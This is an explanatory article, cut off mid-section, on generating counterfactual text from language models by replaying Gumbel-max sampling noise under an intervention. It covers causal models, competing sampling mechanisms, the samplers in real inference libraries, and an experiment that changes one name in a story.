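# Counterfactual text from language models: replaying the sampling noise under an intervention

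## What a counterfactual about generated text is

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes the probability that each possible word or word fragment comes next. A chatbot writes an answer by running such a program repeatedly, adding one fragment at a time. Computing the probabilities involves no randomness, so in principle the same text always gives the same numbers. The program then picks the next fragment at random according to those probabilities, which is why the same model can give two different answers to the same question.

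A counterfactual about generated text states what a particular text would have been if something had been different and the randomness in sampling had stayed the same. The change may be to the wording of the question, a word earlier in the answer, or the model itself. Researchers use counterfactuals to check, for instance, whether a model would have given a fictional woman the same income had she been a man, or whether an edit to a model changed more than intended. To generate one, they represent the randomness as explicit numbers, called the sampling noise, and run the generation again with those numbers fixed. Two groups proposed this method independently in 2024: Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, and Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*. The first group records the noise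 while the model writes, and the second infers possible noise from a finished text.

### How a model produces text

Models work on tokens: words, pieces of words, numbers, punctuation marks and a few special symbols, one of which marks the end of the text. The context is everything the model has to go on at a given moment, meaning the prompt plus whatever it has already produced. A neural network (a long chain of multiplications and simple functions, whose constants, the weights, come from training) turns the context into lists of intermediate numbers called activations. From the last of these lists it computes one score for each token in its vocabulary. That score is the token's logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and a function called the softmax converts the whole set into probabilities:

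p(i) = exp(ℓᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ / T)

Here ℓᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. Huijben, Kool and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity*, describe how all the probability goes to the token with the highest logit as T approaches zero, and how every token becomes equally likely as T grows without limit. Between these extremes, lowering T shifts probability toward the tokens with higher logits. For example, if three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at T = 1, halving the temperature raises the first to about 0.66 and lowers the last to about 0.11.

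The sampler then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. The program appends the token to the context and repeats the process until the sampler draws the end-of-text symbol. An answer of a hundred tokens results from a hundred draws, and each draw affects the probabilities for all later ones.

Many systems trim the list of possible tokens before drawing one. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens up to a chosen total probability. Neither requires much change to this account because, as Ravfogel and colleagues point out, the trimming can be treated as part of the deterministic computation, by giving every excluded token a very low logit and then drawing as usual.

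The program ordinarily keeps no record of how a draw came about, so Chatzi and colleagues call current models stateless. A user can give a model its own half-finished answer with a word replaced, but the standard procedure does not reuse the sampling noise from the first run.

### Three levels of causal question

The vocabulary for stating the problem comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorted causal questions into three levels. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) matches the levels to seeing, doing and imagining. All three levels can apply to a single sentence. Suppose a user asked a model for its favourite colour and got the reply "My favourite colour is green."

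Association is the level of seeing. Someone who finds that reply in a log of conversations might ask how much more likely it makes it that the user had been talking about gardens. They can answer this by counting cases in a large enough log, without running or changing the model. But the count doesn't show how mentioning gardens affects the reply, since users who talk about gardens may differ in other ways too.

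Intervention, the level of doing, concerns what happens when one deliberately changes the prompt. For example, how often will the model reply "green" if one adds "I live by the sea"? To answer this, one runs the changed prompt many times, drawing the tokens afresh each time, and counts the "green" replies. This procedure is called interventional sampling.

Counterfactuals belong to the level of imagining. If the model replied "green" on this occasion, a counterfactual question is whether it would have replied "green" on this same occasion if the prompt had mentioned the sea. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes the upper two levels by direction, with interventional questions typically looking ahead to what will happen and counterfactual ones looking back at something that has already happened to ask about an alternative past.

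Ten thousand runs of the sea prompt will give the share of "green" replies very precisely, but they don't settle the third question, because none of them is the occasion that question is about. Bareinboim and colleagues prove this more generally. For almost all causal systems, in a precise mathematical sense, complete information at one level does not settle the questions at the level above. Their everyday example is aspirin. A trial can show whether aspirin tends to cure headaches, but not whether it stopped a particular person's headache yesterday, because nobody can observe that same headache without the pill.

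Asking the model what it would have said doesn't help either. The question is a new prompt, and the model generates its reply with new random draws, without access to the random numbers behind the old text. Even a sensible reply therefore gives no information about the earlier occasion.

In language research, "counterfactual text" often means a story or sentence rewritten to fit a changed premise in the way a human reader would expect. Such rewrites are judged by human beliefs about the world, and researchers typically train models on examples that people wrote. In the method described here, the model's own machinery determines which counterfactual is correct. If changing a name in the prompt turns a sad ending into a happy one, the happy ending is the correct counterfactual for that model, however odd it looks to a reader. Chatzi and colleagues explicitly acknowledge that their counterfactuals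 may disagree with how people think the world works.

### Structural causal models

Answering a question at the third level takes a description of how each outcome comes about, with the chance part set out separately. The standard form for this is the structural causal model. In the definition that Bareinboim and colleagues give, it has four parts:

- a set U of background variables, whose values come from outside the model (also called exogenous variables, or noise);
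- a set V of variables that the model explains;
- a function for each variable in V, which computes its value from its direct causes (its parents) and its share of the noise, written vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ);
- a probability distribution over the noise.

Their small example is a game with two dice. The dice U₁ and U₂ are the noise, and the players see only the sum, X ← U₁ + U₂, and the difference, Y ← U₁ − U₂. Once the dice have landed, these equations completely determine the sum and the difference. Before anyone looks, the difference is zero with probability 1/6. If the sum is 2, both dice must show one, so the difference is certainly zero.

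An intervention, written do(…) in Pearl's notation, replaces one of the functions and leaves the others and the noise unchanged. Computing the counterfactual then takes three steps, called abduction, action and prediction. Abduction uses what actually happened to work out the noise, or at least to narrow it down. Action replaces the function chosen for the intervention. Prediction recomputes the outcome from the changed set of functions and the noise found in the first step.

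In the dice example, suppose a player sees a sum of 4 and asks what the second number would have been if the rule had multiplied the dice instead of subtracting them. Three equally likely throws give a sum of 4: 1 and 3, 2 and 2, and 3 and 1. Their products are 3, 4 and 3, so the answer is 3 with probability two thirds and 4 with probability one third. If the player had also seen a difference of 2, only the throw of 3 and 1 would remain, and the answer would certainly be 3. A player who ignored the observed sum and threw the dice again under the new rule could get any of the possible products, from 1 to 36. That would be a valid experiment on the new rule, but it would not answer the question about the original throw.

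*A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) uses the same three steps to recover the lower levels. Omitting the action gives the answer to a question of association. Omitting only the abduction leaves the noise with its original distribution and gives the answer to a question of intervention. Interventional sampling from a language model omits the abduction in this way.

In most subjects, counterfactuals are hard to compute because nobody knows the functions. A doctor has no equation that turns a patient's physiology and a dose into a recovery, and the background variables include everything about the patient that no one measured. Bareinboim and colleagues note that scientists who do have the mechanisms can compute or simulate the causal answers. Language models come unusually close to that situation. The operator has every weight, can compute the logits exactly, and can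 keep a copy of the random numbers, but still needs an equation for the draw itself.

### The Gumbel-max trick

A draw from a set of probabilities has to become a function of two things: the logits, and some noise that does not depend on them. The Gumbel-max trick does this. It gives every token its own independent random number, adds that number to the token's logit, and takes the token with the largest sum:

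token = argmaxᵢ (ℓᵢ + Gᵢ)

"Argmax" means the i for which the expression in brackets is largest. The numbers Gᵢ come from the standard Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use to model the largest of a collection of random quantities. The chance that a Gumbel number is below x is exp(−exp(−x)). To produce one, a computer draws a random number r uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes −log(−log r). Gumbel numbers average about 0.58 and are skewed toward high values. An occasional large one allows an improbable token to be chosen.

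This procedure selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. Huijben and colleagues give an intuitive explanation using visitors to a scientific poster session. On average, 8 students and 2 professors arrive per hour, independently of each other, so the first visitor is a student with probability 8/(8 + 2) = 0.8. Similarly, if each token arrives at rate exp(ℓᵢ), its probability of arriving first is proportional to that rate, which gives the softmax. Taking minus the logarithm of a token's arrival time gives its logit plus a Gumbel number, so the earliest token to arrive has the largest sum.

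Ravfogel and colleagues also print the direct proof, which is short. Take T = 1 and write Z for the sum of exp(ℓⱼ) over all tokens. Token i wins with a sum of x if its own sum equals x and every other token's sum lies below x. The density of the first event is exp(ℓᵢ − x) · exp(−exp(ℓᵢ − x)). For each other token j, the chance of lying below x is exp(−exp(ℓⱼ − x)). The noise terms are independent, so one multiplies all these together and integrates over every possible x. The exponents add up, and the sum over tokens collects into Z:

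P(token i wins) = ∫ exp(ℓᵢ) · exp(−x) · exp(−Z · exp(−x)) dx

Substituting v = exp(−x) leaves exp(ℓᵢ) times the integral of exp(−Zv) from zero to infinity. That integral is 1/Z, so the probability is exp(ℓᵢ)/Z, which is the softmax.

Adding the noise to the logits selects the same token as adding it to the log probabilities. Logits and log probabilities differ by log Z, which is the same for every token, so the same token has the highest sum either way. Sampling at temperature T works the same way, with the logits divided by T before the noise is added.

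The proof shows that the trick gives the right probabilities, but not that it is the only way to get them. Other samplers with identical probabilities can give different counterfactuals, so choosing this one is an assumption that needs its own argument.

### One draw, made twice

In the favourite colour example, the model has written "My favourite colour is" and is about to sample the next token. To keep the example small, we consider only three candidates. Blue has probability 0.5, green 0.3 and purple 0.2. The sampled noise is 0.10 for blue, 1.00 for green and 0.20 for purple. Adding "I live by the sea" to the prompt changes the probabilities to 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and we assume that the words before the colour stay the same.

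| | Blue | Green | Purple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Its logarithm | −0.69 | −1.20 | −1.61 |
| Noise | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Sum | −0.59 | **−0.20** | −1.41 |
| Probability with the sea in the prompt | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Its logarithm | −0.51 | −2.30 | −1.20 |
| The same noise | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Sum | **−0.41** | −1.30 | −1.00 |

In the original run, blue was more likely than green, but green had the largest sum because its noise was high. With the changed prompt and the same noise, green's log probability falls by 1.10. Its noise is no longer high enough to make up the difference, so blue has the largest sum. The counterfactual therefore has a definite answer. If the prompt had mentioned the sea, this reply would have been "My favourite colour is blue."

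Now suppose somebody runs the changed prompt with new noise. The result is blue with probability 0.6, green with 0.1 and purple with 0.3, whatever the first reply was. This correctly describes what the changed prompt tends to produce, but it doesn't answer the question about this reply, because the prompt and the noise have both changed and either could have changed the colour. Even with the original prompt, new noise would give a colour other than green 70 per cent of the time, while replaying the old noise would always give green.

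Collecting more pairs of replies does not remove the confusion. If we regenerate many replies to the original prompt with fresh noise, the colour changes in 61 per cent of pairs under the sea prompt and 62 per cent under the unchanged prompt. Anyone who measured the effect of the sea by counting altered replies would conclude that it had none. With shared noise, the colour changes in about 22 per cent of pairs under the sea prompt and in none under the unchanged prompt.

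Averaged over all possible noise, however, the replayed draws are 60 per cent blue, 10 per cent green and 30 per cent purple, the same as the fresh ones. A researcher who only wants to know how much more often the model produces "blue" under the intervention therefore doesn't need counterfactuals. Interventional sampling is enough, and it requires no assumption about how the sampler works internally.

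Often nobody saved the noise. The reply still gives some information about it, because green's sum must have been the largest for green to win. The change of prompt lowers green's chances relative to both rivals, so any noise that gives green after the change must also have given green before it. Green comes up 30 per cent of the time before the change and 10 per cent after it, so if the original reply was green, the counterfactual reply is green with probability one third. A longer calculation splits the rest into about 41 per cent blue and 25 per cent purple. This is abduction with incomplete evidence, as with the player who saw only the sum of the dice. The result differs both from the single answer that the recorded noise gives and from a fresh draw, which gives 10 per cent green, 60 per cent blue and 30 per cent purple.

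The same distinction applies at every token of a longer text. Chatzi and colleagues illustrate it with a made-up reply in which a model names blue as its favourite colour and adds that it is the colour of the sea. If the model keeps "blue" but generates the rest with fresh noise, it may thank the user for asking instead of mentioning the sea. It may do the same if "purple" replaces "blue" and the noise is fresh, in which case the second sentence has changed for reasons unrelated to the colour. If "purple" replaces "blue" and the model reuses the original noise, the second sentence keeps its structure but mentions lavender instead of the sea.

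Computers generate random numbers from a starting value, the seed. Reusing the seed does not reproduce the old noise when the model restarts from the middle of a reply, as the same paper notes. Part of the old output has become input, but the stream of random numbers begins again from its start. If the model restarts after the fifth token of the reply, the sixth token gets the noise that had belonged to the first. The noise has to stay fixed at each position in the text.

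### The model as a set of equations

With the draw in this form, the whole process of generation becomes a structural causal model. Write x for the prompt, w₁, w₂ and so on for the generated tokens, and uₜ(v) for the noise that token v receives at position t. In slightly simplified notation, the version that Ravfogel and colleagues use is:

hₜ = f(x, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁; θ)

ℓₜ = E · hₜ + b

wₜ = argmaxᵥ (ℓₜ(v) + uₜ(v))

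The first line is the neural network, which uses weights θ to turn the preceding text into a list of activations hₜ. The second converts those activations into logits, using a table of weights E and a list of constants b. The third is the Gumbel-max draw. All the randomness comes from the noise terms uₜ(v), which are independent of one another and of everything else. Given the prompt, the weights and the noise, the equations produce exactly one text.

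The usual theory of structural models assumes a finite number of variables, but a generated text has no fixed maximum length in principle. Chatzi and colleagues handle this by setting a maximum number of tokens, as any real system does. Ravfogel and colleagues instead extend the definition to infinitely many variables. This works because each token depends only on earlier ones, so one can always compute the tokens in order from the first.

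An intervention can enter these equations at four places.

The simplest intervention is to replace the prompt x. We then recompute the reply from its first token, using the original noise at each position. The question about the sea was an example.

An intervention replaces the equation for one token with a fixed value, such as w₅ = "purple". The tokens before it stay the same, and the program recomputes every token after it from the new context and that token's old noise. The altered token affects later ones only through the context, by shifting their logits. When the shift is too small to change which token is selected, the original token appears again, so a replayed text may match the original word for word for some distance before diverging.

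Changing the weights means replacing θ, E or b, which gives a different model. The new model could be the original after further training, or after an edit meant to alter a single fact. It is run with the same noise as the original model, position by position. The logits can differ from the first token onwards, even though the context is the same at that point, and once one token differs, the context for later tokens differs too.

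The last place to intervene is the activations. Researchers leave the weights unchanged and insert an extra operation that alters hₜ, either between the first and second lines or at some layer inside f. They do this to remove or reverse a concept, such as gender, in the activations. The operation usually applies at every step, so its effects mix with those of the changed context, as they do with an edit to the weights.

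In all four cases, the noise covers only the positions in the original text. If the counterfactual text is longer, Ravfogel and colleagues draw new Gumbel noise for the extra positions, so that part is an ordinary random continuation of a counterfactual beginning.

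## Why a sampling mechanism has to be chosen: the sepsis simulator

Researchers had to justify using the Gumbel-max trick in medicine before anyone used it for counterfactual text. In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) used Gumbel noise to estimate what would have happened to individual patients under a different treatment. Ravfogel and colleagues draw on their argument for choosing the Gumbel-max trick.

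### Questions about individual patients

When a patient dies in hospital, the family may ask whether different care would have prevented the death. Malpractice cases raise much the same question, since establishing fault requires showing that the injury would not have happened but for the lapse in care. Oberst and Sontag asked it about computer-made treatment policies. A policy picks a treatment at each step from the patient's condition, and reinforcement learning finds a policy by maximising a numerical reward. Trying a new policy on real patients is risky, so researchers use off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well the policy would do from the records of patients whose doctors chose the treatments themselves. The result is an average, which can be badly wrong and gives a doctor nothing specific to check.

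The test case was a simple simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A simulated patient has four vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose), each at one of a few levels such as low, normal or high. The treatments are antibiotics, drugs that raise blood pressure, and mechanical ventilation. The patient dies if three or more vital signs are abnormal at once, and goes home when all four are normal and all treatment has stopped. The score is +1 if the patient goes home, −1 if the patient dies, and 0 if neither happens within 20 steps. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more.

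The simulated doctors followed a very good policy, computed with full knowledge of the simulator, but 5 per cent of the time they took a different action at random. Oberst and Sontag recorded 1,000 patients treated by these doctors. They then hid glucose and diabetes from the records and counted how often each remaining combination of condition and treatment led to each next condition. They used these counts as a model of how patients respond, and the new policy was the best one under that model. They expected this policy to do badly in the actual simulator because it was based on few patients and ignored glucose.

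Across 100 repetitions of the whole exercise, the doctors earned an average reward of 0.31. The learned model predicted 0.81 for the new policy, but the policy earned −0.27 when Oberst and Sontag ran it in the simulator. A second standard method, which reweights the recorded patients by how well their treatment fits the new policy, gave an average of 0.61, with results ranging from −0.42 to 0.99. The hidden variables explain only part of the failure. Even with glucose and diabetes visible, the model predicted 0.58 for a policy that actually earned −0.19. The small number of patients may be another cause.

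Oberst and Sontag then computed counterfactuals for 1,000 recorded patients. For each patient, they inferred Gumbel noise that fitted the recorded course of the illness and replayed that course in the learned model, with the new policy choosing the treatments. They did this five times per patient because many noise values fit the same record. A replay matches the record exactly until the new policy picks a different treatment. About 10 per cent of the patients died in the record but survived in most of their replays.

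One such patient had dangerously low glucose at several points, and the new policy would have stopped her treatment anyway. She went home quickly in all five replays. The learned model does not include glucose, and most recorded patients whose other three vital signs were normal did go home once treatment stopped, so stopping treatment almost always looks like a good idea in the model. A doctor reading her chart would see the low glucose and reject the conclusion that she would have gone home.

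The counterfactuals were therefore no more accurate than the model that produced them, and on average they were about as optimistic as its plain prediction. They were useful because they pointed to the patients whose charts would expose the error. But which patients they point to depends on the mechanism assumed for how chance produces outcomes. Oberst and Sontag prove that the counterfactual rewards always average to the policy's ordinary expected reward in the model. Different mechanisms give individual patients different rewards with the same average, so they can flag different people for review.

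### The same probabilities, different counterfactuals

Suppose, for example, that there are three possible outcomes, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an intervention changes these to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. A common way to draw an outcome is inverse transform sampling. Whoever implements it divides the line from 0 to 1 into intervals whose lengths are the probabilities, placing them in an order of their choice. The sampler then picks one uniform random number and returns the outcome whose interval contains it.

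| Order | Before the intervention | After the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A: 0 to 0.5; B: 0.5 to 0.8; C: 0.8 to 1 | A: 0 to 0.5; B: 0.5 to 0.7; C: 0.7 to 1 |
| B, A, C | B: 0 to 0.3; A: 0.3 to 0.8; C: 0.8 to 1 | B: 0 to 0.2; A: 0.2 to 0.7; C: 0.7 to 1 |

Suppose the outcome was A. In the first order, the random number must have been below 0.5. Any such number still gives A after the intervention, so an observed A never changes. In the second order, the number was between 0.3 and 0.8. The top fifth of that range, above 0.7, now gives C, so an observed A becomes C in 20 per cent of cases.

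Gumbel-max gives a third answer. Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, prove a formula for the chance that outcome i occurs both before and after, when the probabilities change from p to q and the Gumbel noise stays the same:

P(i both times) = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ≠ᵢ max(pⱼ/pᵢ, qⱼ/qᵢ))

For A this is 1/(1 + 0.6 + 0.6), or about 0.45. Since A occurs half the time to begin with, an observed A stays A in 10 cases out of 11 and becomes C in the other.

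We can't tell these three samplers apart with any amount of data, because they match one another in how often they produce A, B and C, both before and after the intervention. Even stranger mechanisms would also fit these probabilities. A makes up exactly half of the outcomes before and after, so a mechanism could turn every A into B or C and every B or C into A and still produce the correct rates.

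### Counterfactual stability

Some of these mechanisms seem unreasonable, and Oberst and Sontag give an example with four states. The intervention lowers the probability of state 1 from 0.25 to zero and that of state 3 from 0.30 to 0.25, raises that of state 4 from 0.20 to 0.50, and leaves that of state 2 at 0.25. With the intervals stacked in numerical order, an observed state 2 always becomes state 3. This is odd, because the intervention made state 3 less likely and left the probability of state 2 unchanged. If states 3 and 4 swap places in the stack, an observed state 2 always becomes state 4.

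To rule out results like the first one, they propose a condition called counterfactual stability. Let p be the probabilities before the intervention and p′ those after it, and suppose that i is the observed outcome. For every other outcome j,

if p′ᵢ/pᵢ ≥ p′ⱼ/pⱼ, then P(counterfactual outcome is j, given that i occurred) = 0.

In words, the outcome can change from i to j only if the intervention multiplied j's probability by a larger factor than i's.

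Gumbel-max always meets this condition, and the proof takes three lines. If i won the original draw, its sum was larger than j's:

log pᵢ + Gᵢ > log pⱼ + Gⱼ

If j wins after the intervention, then with the same noise

log p′ᵢ + Gᵢ < log p′ⱼ + Gⱼ

Subtracting the first inequality from the second removes the noise and leaves log(p′ᵢ/pᵢ) < log(p′ⱼ/pⱼ). So the intervention must have multiplied j's probability by a larger factor than i's.

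When there are only two outcomes, stability determines the counterfactual. It then implies monotonicity, an older assumption that epidemiologists use. Under monotonicity, a treatment that raises the chance of survival overall never kills anyone who would have survived without it. With three or more outcomes, many different counterfactuals can satisfy stability. In the example with A, B and C, the factors are 1, 2/3 and 1.5, so an observed C can't change and nothing can turn into B. C's probability rises by 0.1, but stability doesn't determine how much of that comes from A and how much from B. If all of it comes from B, an observed A never changes. If all of it comes from A, an observed A changes in 20 per cent of cases, and an equal amount of probability moves from B to A. The two stacking orders are the two extremes that stability allows, and Gumbel-max falls between them.

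For language models, inverse transform sampling would order the intervals by the tokens' numbering in the vocabulary, so the counterfactual would depend on an arbitrary order. Ravfogel and colleagues reject the method for this reason. They also note that Chatzi and colleagues found it to produce counterfactual texts less similar to the originals than Gumbel-max does.

### The argument from theories of choice

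Stability favours Gumbel-max without singling it out, so Ravfogel and colleagues add a second argument, which comes from psychology. In 1927 Louis Thurstone described a choice between several options as a contest. Each option has a fixed value, a random disturbance is added to it, and the person picks the option with the largest total. Thurstone used disturbances with a normal distribution. In 1959 Duncan Luce proposed an axiom about choices, under which the ratio between the probabilities of two options doesn't depend on what else is on offer. The softmax satisfies this axiom, because removing a token rescales all the remaining probabilities by the same factor. John Yellott worked out in 1977 when the two theories agree, and Ravfogel and colleagues use his result to prove that a Thurstone contest with softmax probabilities must have Gumbel noise. Their theorem assumes that:

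- the draw adds noise to one fixed number per token and takes the largest sum;
- the noise values are independent and all follow the same distribution;
- the fixed numbers are the logits that the softmax uses, and there are more than two tokens;
- the softmax gives the right probabilities for every subset of the vocabulary as well as for the whole of it, which Yellott calls a complete choice experiment.

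The last assumption is easy to accept for a language model, since one can delete any tokens and rescale the probabilities of the rest. There must be more than two tokens because, with two, only the difference between their noise values matters, and Gumbel noise with its sign reversed has the same distribution of differences, so it would work equally well.

The theorem depends mainly on its first assumption, that each token gets its own independent noise. Anyone who has already decided on that has no further choice to make. But stacked intervals use one random number for all the tokens, so they are not a Thurstone contest and the theorem doesn't exclude them. It also doesn't exclude a contest in which one token's noise depends on another's. Ravfogel and colleagues describe their use of Thurstone as an appeal to precedent and acknowledge that other mechanisms exist, some of which may also be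 stable. Thurstone's theory is also about how people choose, which makes it weak evidence about how a computer program draws tokens.

### Choosing a different mechanism, or none

Lorberbom and colleagues think the choice of mechanism should depend on its purpose. Any mechanism pairs outcomes before an intervention with outcomes after it. For estimating the average effect of a treatment from few samples, the best pairing is the one that makes the estimate vary least. They built a family of mechanisms that all give the same probabilities but pair the outcomes differently, and trained them to reduce this variance. The trained mechanisms gave estimates that varied less than Gumbel-max's, including on questions that were not in the training set.

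Gumbel-max is stable, but it doesn't change outcomes as rarely as possible. In the example with A, B and C, at least 10 per cent of draws have to change because C's probability rises by 0.1. Stacking in the order A, B, C achieves that minimum, while Gumbel-max changes about 14.5 per cent. The best possible pairing keeps the outcome the same at most twice as often as Gumbel-max does. With three or more outcomes, no single mechanism can be best for every pair of distributions. A pairing can be tailored to two known distributions, but a causal mechanism has to fix in advance what the same noise would give under any intervention. So when a replayed text differs from the original, the change in probabilities may not have forced every difference.

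Haugh and Singal (2022) raise a more basic objection in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*. They argue that stability needs to be supported by subject knowledge and can allow results it seems designed to prevent. Suppose a patient's outcome is bad, better or best with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 without treatment, and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 with it. Suppose doctors also know that the treatment never makes anyone worse. An untreated patient had the "better" outcome. Treatment multiplies the probability of that outcome by two thirds and leaves the probability of "bad" unchanged, so stability permits the conclusion that this patient would have had a bad outcome if treated. Gumbel-max produces this result in about 6 per cent of such cases, while stacked intervals in the order bad, better, best never produce it.

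Most tokens have no such ranking, so the objection matters less for ordinary text. It does apply when a model answers with a grade. Someone might reasonably want an improved essay never to get a lower grade with the same noise, and Gumbel-max doesn't guarantee this.

Haugh and Singal avoid choosing a mechanism. Their method searches all the mechanisms that fit the known probabilities and reports the lowest and highest answers. They consider a woman who died of breast cancer after her insurer refused to pay for routine scans, and a court that wants to know the probability that the scans would have saved her. If there are good reasons to assume stability, or to assume that better care never makes a patient worse, either assumption can be added to narrow the range. In the earlier example, the chance that an observed A would change is between 0 and 100 per cent given the probabilities alone,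 and between 0 and 20 per cent if stability is also assumed. Oberst and Sontag had left open whether Gumbel-max is the only mechanism that satisfies stability. Haugh and Singal use their method to answer this question, and report that it is not.

### What real samplers do

Nobody can look up how chance enters a patient's illness, but a language model's operator can read the sampler's code. If the code uses Gumbel noise, Gumbel-max describes how the text was actually sampled, and we don't need arguments from psychology to justify using it.

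Many language models run on PyTorch, a software library that uses the function torch.multinomial to draw from a list of probabilities. A reply in *Strange behavior with torch.multinomial and seeding of the random generator*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, explains that the function generates an exponential random number for each option, divides the option's probability by it, and returns the option with the largest result. The user who started the thread kept resetting the seed and changing the probabilities, and thought it was a fault that the answer stayed the same. The user had accidentally run a counterfactual experiment, in which the noise was the same each time and the new probabilities did not change which option had the largest result.

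Dividing by exponential noise is the same as Gumbel-max. An exponential random number q exceeds t with probability exp(−t). Taking logarithms doesn't affect which option is largest, so

argmaxᵢ (pᵢ / qᵢ) = argmaxᵢ (log pᵢ − log qᵢ)

The chance that −log q is below x equals the chance that q is above exp(−x), which is exp(−exp(−x)), so −log q follows the Gumbel distribution. PyTorch's code for generating Gumbel numbers, quoted in another forum thread, *Is there an expected distribution for torch.empty?*, uses this identity by taking minus the logarithm of exponential noise.

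An inference engine is a program that runs a trained model and serves its replies to users. In an older version of one such engine, vLLM, *topk_topp_sampler* divides the probabilities by exponential noise and picks the largest result. The current version still generates exponential noise in its standard routine, and the developers label the routine for ordinary processors as Gumbel-max sampling.

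On Nvidia's graphics chips, however, vLLM can pass the draw to FlashInfer, a faster library that uses rejection sampling. Such a sampler generally proposes a candidate and tries again if the candidate fails a test. According to a comment in the code, the results are only "statistically equivalent" to those of the standard routine, so the probabilities are the same but the counterfactuals may differ. vLLM can use FlashInfer when a user has set top-k or top-p and no request in the batch has its own seed. A single request with its own seed sends the whole batch back to the standard routine, so the sampler used for one user's reply can depend on another user's settings. On one type of AMD chip, when no request uses top-k, top-p or a seed, all the requests in a batch share the same noise. Each reply still has the correct probabilities, but replies in the same batch are no longer independent.

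Reading the code therefore settles the mechanism for only some texts. If the standard routine drew the tokens, Gumbel-max gives the actual system's counterfactuals, provided the noise is known. If FlashInfer drew them, a Gumbel-max counterfactual describes a different sampler attached to the same model. A researcher who wants to know what a particular system would have written has to use that system's sampler, even if it stacks intervals in an arbitrary order. But the server's library doesn't matter for comparing the probabilities of two models, so a researcher doing that can choose Gumbel-max because it is stable.

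Even with the right routine, the noise can be hard to reproduce or slightly faulty. In *Odd result using multinomial num_samples 1 vs larger sizes*, a PyTorch user found that, with a fixed seed, the first draw changed depending on whether the program asked for one draw or several. Users in *Bug in torch.multinomial* traced slightly wrong frequencies to an apparent fault in the generator of exponential numbers. Storing the noise values, or the seed with the exact software version, is safer than storing the seed alone. Users of a commercial service usually have neither the noise nor the sampler's code, so Gumbel-max remains an assumption for their texts, as it was for the patients.

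## Changing one name in a story and replaying the sampling noise

Chatzi and colleagues ran the sampler themselves, so they knew how chance entered their texts. They took two small open models from 2024, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, drew every token with the Gumbel-max trick, and saved what they needed to repeat the draws. They could then change a word in a finished text and compute how the rest would have come out. They tried this on a story about a sea captain, on replies to 2,000 prompts and, to look for bias, on fictional census records.

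### Storing the generator's state

The obvious way to keep the noise is to save every Gumbel number. Each position uses one number for every token in the vocabulary, and Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. A 200-token story would need more than 25 million numbers, or about 100 megabytes, for a text that takes up roughly one kilobyte.

Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator instead, which is much smaller. The generator is a deterministic program, and its state is a few integers that it uses to compute each new number and then updates. Restoring an earlier state produces the same numbers again. According to the paper, a state in PyTorch consists of 16 integers, so saving one for each token of the 200-token story takes 3,200 integers. The program has to generate the Gumbel numbers again during the replay, but this takes little computation compared with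 running the network.

The whole procedure goes as follows:

1. Generate the original text, and save the generator's state before drawing each token.
2. Choose a position, and replace the text up to and including that position with an edited version.
3. For the next position, restore the saved state and regenerate its Gumbel numbers.
4. Run the network on the prompt and the edited text to get new log probabilities.
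5. Add the noise to the log probabilities, and append the token with the largest sum.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the end-of-text symbol wins or the text reaches its maximum length.

The saved states let the program enter the stream of random numbers in the middle of a text, whereas a single seed restarts the stream from the beginning. The program could also start from the seed and discard the numbers used for the skipped tokens, but this only works if we know exactly how many numbers each draw used.

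### Captain Lyra and Captain Maeve

Chatzi and colleagues asked Llama for a short fantasy story about a captain, with either a happy or a sad ending, at a temperature of 0.9. The model's story began with Captain Lyra at the helm of her ship, the "Maelstrom's Fury". They kept the first sentence but changed "Lyra" to "Maeve", then generated the rest of the story twice, once with new sampling noise and once with the original noise.

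| | Lyra, original | Maeve, fresh noise | Maeve, original noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second sentence begins | "For years, she had sailed the seven seas" | "For years, she'd sailed the waves" | As in the original |
| The Golden Isle grants | A single wish | Eternal youth | A single wish |
| The captain finds | A chest of gold, but the island fades when she touches it | A goddess, who vanishes and leaves a small box | Her lost love Eamon, after wishing for his return |
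| Ending | She has given up her crew and family for riches | She learns that the price of eternal youth is never finding it | The two kiss at sunset |

With fresh noise, the story diverges from the original after three words. This is weak evidence that the name caused the change, since fresh noise would probably have produced a different story for Lyra too.

With the original noise, the first 28 regenerated words match the original. The name may have changed the probabilities at those positions, but never enough to change the sampled token. The original then continues with "Lyra finally spotted the island", while the replay has "she finally spotted its shimmering shores". The plots then diverge, and the sad ending becomes a happy one.

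The two stories first differ exactly where the original repeats the captain's name. Chatzi and colleagues find it surprising that the name mattered at all, and conclude that the model's probabilities are sensitive even to minor changes, but the location of the first difference suggests a simpler explanation for it. Suppose each name is one token, the model treats the two names as interchangeable, and the next word is either the captain's name or "she", with probability 0.5 each. In the replay, "Maeve" has the same probability that "Lyra" had but different noise, because every token has its own Gumbel number.

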